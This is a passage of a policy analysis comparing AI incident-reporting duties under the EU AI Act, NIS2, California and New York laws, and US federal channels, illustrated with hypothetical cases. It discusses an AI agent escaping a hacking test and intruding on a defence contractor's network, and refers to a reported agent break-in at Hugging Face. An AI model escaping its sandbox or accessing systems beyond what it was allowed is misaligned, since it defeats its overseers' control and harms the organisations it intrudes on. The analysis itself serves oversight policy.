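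The developer might never hear about the strike in any case. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories of the Code must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them. A defence ministry could report the strike this way but doesn't have to.

If the armed forces are American, the strike is probably not reportable in California or New York, because an officer made the decision. This would be true even without the exclusion for lawful federal activity in subdivision (c)(2)(B).

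The October practices don't cover a bad recommendation either, because the model took no uninstructed action. Military investigators may know what went wrong, and Congress may later receive the casualty figures, but no civilian AI authority would receive an incident report.

### 6. A shared surveillance system misidentifies people in police use

A European company sells the same facial recognition system to an army and a police force, and the system misidentifies several people during a police search. The police use brings the system within the AI Act despite Article 2(3), and Annex III lists remote biometric identification as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, Article 73 will require the company to report errors that lead to a listed harm, such as serious injuries during a mistaken arrest. Wrongful arrests alone could breach fundamental-rights obligations under Article 3(49)(c), but the Commission's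 draft guidance would limit reports to large-scale interference with those rights. If the system was already on the market and has not changed, the company may have until August 2030 to comply, because police forces are public authorities.

This incident report would go to more civilian bodies than any of the others. Article 74(8) normally makes a data protection authority the recipient for biometric systems that police use. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, Article 73(7) requires that authority to inform the national bodies that protect those rights, which could include an equality commission. Article 73(11) also requires that the European Commission be told immediately (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 78(3) restricts further disclosure of sensitive police information.

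The American state laws don't apply because subdivision (f) limits them to models trained on broad data and designed for general output, and a specialised face-matching system is neither. The October practices don't apply either, because a wrong match isn't an uninstructed action.

### 7. An agent escapes a test and enters a defence contractor's network

While a developer is testing how well an agent can hack, the agent breaks out and enters the network of a company that makes military aircraft. Article 2(3) doesn't exclude the incident merely because the victim does defence work, since the exclusion depends on the purpose and use of the AI system. As with the attack on Hugging Face, it is unclear whether Article 2(8) exempts the test and whether the intrusion caused a harm listed in Article 3(49), which doesn't clearly cover stolen aircraft designs.

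The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* (2026) takes a firmer view of that attack. The alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. This answers the objection about testing fairly well, but it doesn't establish that the attack was a *serious* incident. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (July 2026) leaves that question open because the answer depends on consequences that were still under investigation.

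In California, a loss of control counts under subdivision (d)(3) only if someone is injured. The developer might have to report the escape as deception under (d)(4), but Arnold and Llerena think the hardest part of that test is showing that catastrophic risk materially increased. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities slightly increases its potential for harm. An agent's access to weapons designs would be stronger evidence of a material increase than its access to a platform for sharing models.

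The contractor's data could also make the incident reportable under (d)(2). An unsupervised cyberattack qualifies if it causes more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", and plans for a military aircraft could be worth that much. The developer would probably have to report if the agent deleted the only copy, but if it only copied the plans, a lawyer could argue that the contractor hadn't lost them. The result is the same under New York law.

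The escape is a control incident under the October practices, which encourage the developer to report it to the contractor and to the specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The contractor may itself have a binding duty to report.

### The results

"Required" in the table means a law obliges the developer or provider to report. "Voluntary" means an official channel accepts such reports but no law requires them. "Excluded" covers any event outside the reporting rules, whatever the reason, and "unclear" means the text can be read either way. The federal column combines the October practices with CISA's voluntary reporting form.

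| Case | EU | California | New York | US federal channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Help with a biological weapon, no harm | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2. The same, with more than 50 casualties | Required | Required | Required | Excluded |
| 3. Capability found before release | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 4. Stolen weights, no known injury | Unclear; signatories have agreed to report | Excluded | Excluded | Voluntary |
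| 5. Mistaken military strike | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 6. Errors in police surveillance | Required from December 2027, if a listed harm follows | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 7. Escaped agent in a contractor's network | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Voluntary |

"Voluntary" is the better description for the federal column because the White House task force's October demand for incident reports has no known statute behind it. Some accounts treat the demand as a requirement. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* presents it as the end of reporting on a company's own initiative and the start of mandatory accountability. If the demand did have legal force, it would cover the escaped agent and probably the biological attack, since both are incidents involving a company's model in the ordinary sense.

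### Cyber incident rules as a backstop

Laws on cyberattacks mostly require the victim to report. They can therefore apply to the stolen weights and the escaped agent, which involve a network break-in, but not to a chatbot that teaches a user about pathogens.

#### Defence contractors

For the escaped agent, the strongest existing rule in the United States is a clause in Pentagon contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012. It requires contractors to report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), 72,000 contractors and subcontractors already report under it. The clause also covers companies without security clearances if they handle controlled unclassified information, although Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes the duty as one for cleared contractors.

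If the agent reached a system holding such information, the aircraft maker would have to report. It would also have to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give the Pentagon access to them if asked. The Pentagon may share what it learns with other affected organisations and law enforcement, but the clause doesn't require it to tell Cal OES, the AI Office or the company that built the agent.

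The Pentagon may also learn very little about the AI. According to HSF Kramer, Hugging Face could not identify the model responsible when it first disclosed the attack on its systems. OpenAI says it learned of the problem only after that disclosure. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI services, but their safety filters blocked the malicious code, so it used an open model on its own servers. A defence contractor would have even more reason to keep its data in-house. Its 72-hour report might therefore describe an unusually fast hacker without mentioning AI.

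The clause is less useful when a foreign state steals an AI developer's weights. It applies only if the developer has a contract that includes it, and the weights of a commercial model aren't defence information merely because the Pentagon also uses the model.

#### CISA

Federal civilian agencies must already report cyber incidents, but most companies can choose whether to report them to CISA. The agency introduced a more detailed form on 9 November 2026, with questions about malware, hacking techniques and insider threats, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The form could help CISA notice that the same spies had attacked two AI laboratories, if both chose to report.

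CISA's pending rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would probably require a large AI developer to report stolen weights, because the rule covers the information technology sector. Of the measures close to completion, it would do the most to fill the gap left by the state laws. The rule would also cover the aircraft maker, but the company might not have to report twice. The National Law Review describes an exception for reports to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

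The CIRCIA statute exempts these reports from federal and state freedom-of-information laws, so they would reach a civilian security agency but not the public. The final text, which was still under White House review on 11 November, could be narrower than the 2024 proposal because companies have complained about the proposal's scope and cost.

#### NIS2 and its national security exclusion

Article 23 of the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive has a much lower reporting threshold than the AI Act. It covers incidents that have caused *or are capable of causing* severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. An aircraft maker could therefore have to report an intrusion that hasn't yet harmed anyone. HSF Kramer notes that the duty is the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

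NIS2 covers only some arms manufacturers. It lists sectors by the EU's statistical codes for economic activity, and its entry for transport equipment includes aircraft and military fighting vehicles. Weapons and ammunition have a different code, which isn't on the list. A company that makes only artillery shells would therefore be covered only for another reason, such as also running a listed digital service.

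NIS2 has its own national security exclusion in Article 2, which automatically applies to public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement. A private contractor remains covered unless its government exempts it, and a government can exempt only the contractor's work in those fields or for those bodies. So the same intrusion could be reportable in one member state and not in another. Even without an exemption, no one has to supply information if disclosing it would be contrary to essential security or defence interests.

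This is a better design than Article 2(3) of the AI Act in one respect, because a contractor can't decide for itself that it is exempt.

#### Investors and personal data

A developer listed on a US stock exchange must also disclose the theft of its weights to investors if the theft is material. This is the only backstop that informs the public directly. It too has a national security exception, which lets the US attorney general delay the disclosure if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

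Privacy law could apply if the escaped agent reached personal data, such as the aircraft maker's staff records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company would normally have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, though it could supply missing details later. All 50 American states also have breach-notification laws, which differ in what they cover. A privacy regulator would learn whose records the agent had seen, but might not learn that it had also copied the designs of a military aircraft.

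### Why the reports go missing

Seventeen of the 28 cells in the table are "excluded", and none is excluded solely because of a national security exemption. If legislators deleted every such exemption, the clearest change would be in the EU result for the mistaken strike, because the model's developer would probably have to report the deaths under Article 55 if it learned of them. The result for the American states would stay the same because an officer approved the strike.

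The exemptions matter most when armed forces use AI themselves, and much less when civilian AI helps someone else make a weapon. If the military had been using the surveillance system when it misidentified people, Article 2(3) would probably have kept the errors from reaching the data protection authority. An unsupervised American cyber operation that killed more than 50 people would have to be reported to California if lawful federal activity were not excluded.

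Harm thresholds account for eight of the excluded cells: the chatbot's help and the pre-release finding in the EU and both states, and the stolen weights in the two states. These thresholds are unrelated to national security and would work the same way for an AI system that controlled lifts. They are also the main reason the escaped agent is hard to classify. Lowering them would have the largest effect on civilian reporting, although the EU would also have to change Article 2(8) before it could require reports of findings made in testing.

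Arnold and Llerena suggest replacing the harm test with a test of whether an event would change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They would include unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. The three cases that the harm thresholds leave out would all qualify, as would the escaped agent. The test's weakness is that companies would have to judge what officials don't already know, so an agency would need the power to write more precise rules, which Arnold and Llerena recommend granting.

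Four more cells are excluded because the California and New York laws cover only frontier models and a short list of extreme acts. That leaves out a face-matching system and a bad recommendation that a human accepted. This limit is reasonable for laws about catastrophes, and other laws can deal with police errors. It is less reasonable for the strike, because the military conducts its own investigations but does not have to report any of them to a civilian AI authority.

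The remaining five are in the federal column, where the practices cover agents acting without instructions but not misuse, test results or bad advice. In the two cells marked "voluntary" there, the developer has no duty to report either. So three of the seven incidents could go unreported to both civilian and security authorities without anyone breaking a clear reporting duty: the help with a weapon that nobody used, the capability found before release and, for a private company without the relevant defence contract, the theft of the weights. A secret report to a security agency would partly make up for the lack of a civilian one, but nobody has to make one in these cases.

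CIRCIA may soon fill this gap for stolen weights. The escaped agent is the next most likely case to come under a federal reporting duty, because it resembles the incidents that led the White House task force to work on reporting. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), task force chair Jay Clayton talks about holding companies responsible for AI products that hack government or private websites. A rule written for those products would not cover a chatbot that answers a user's questions about a pathogen.
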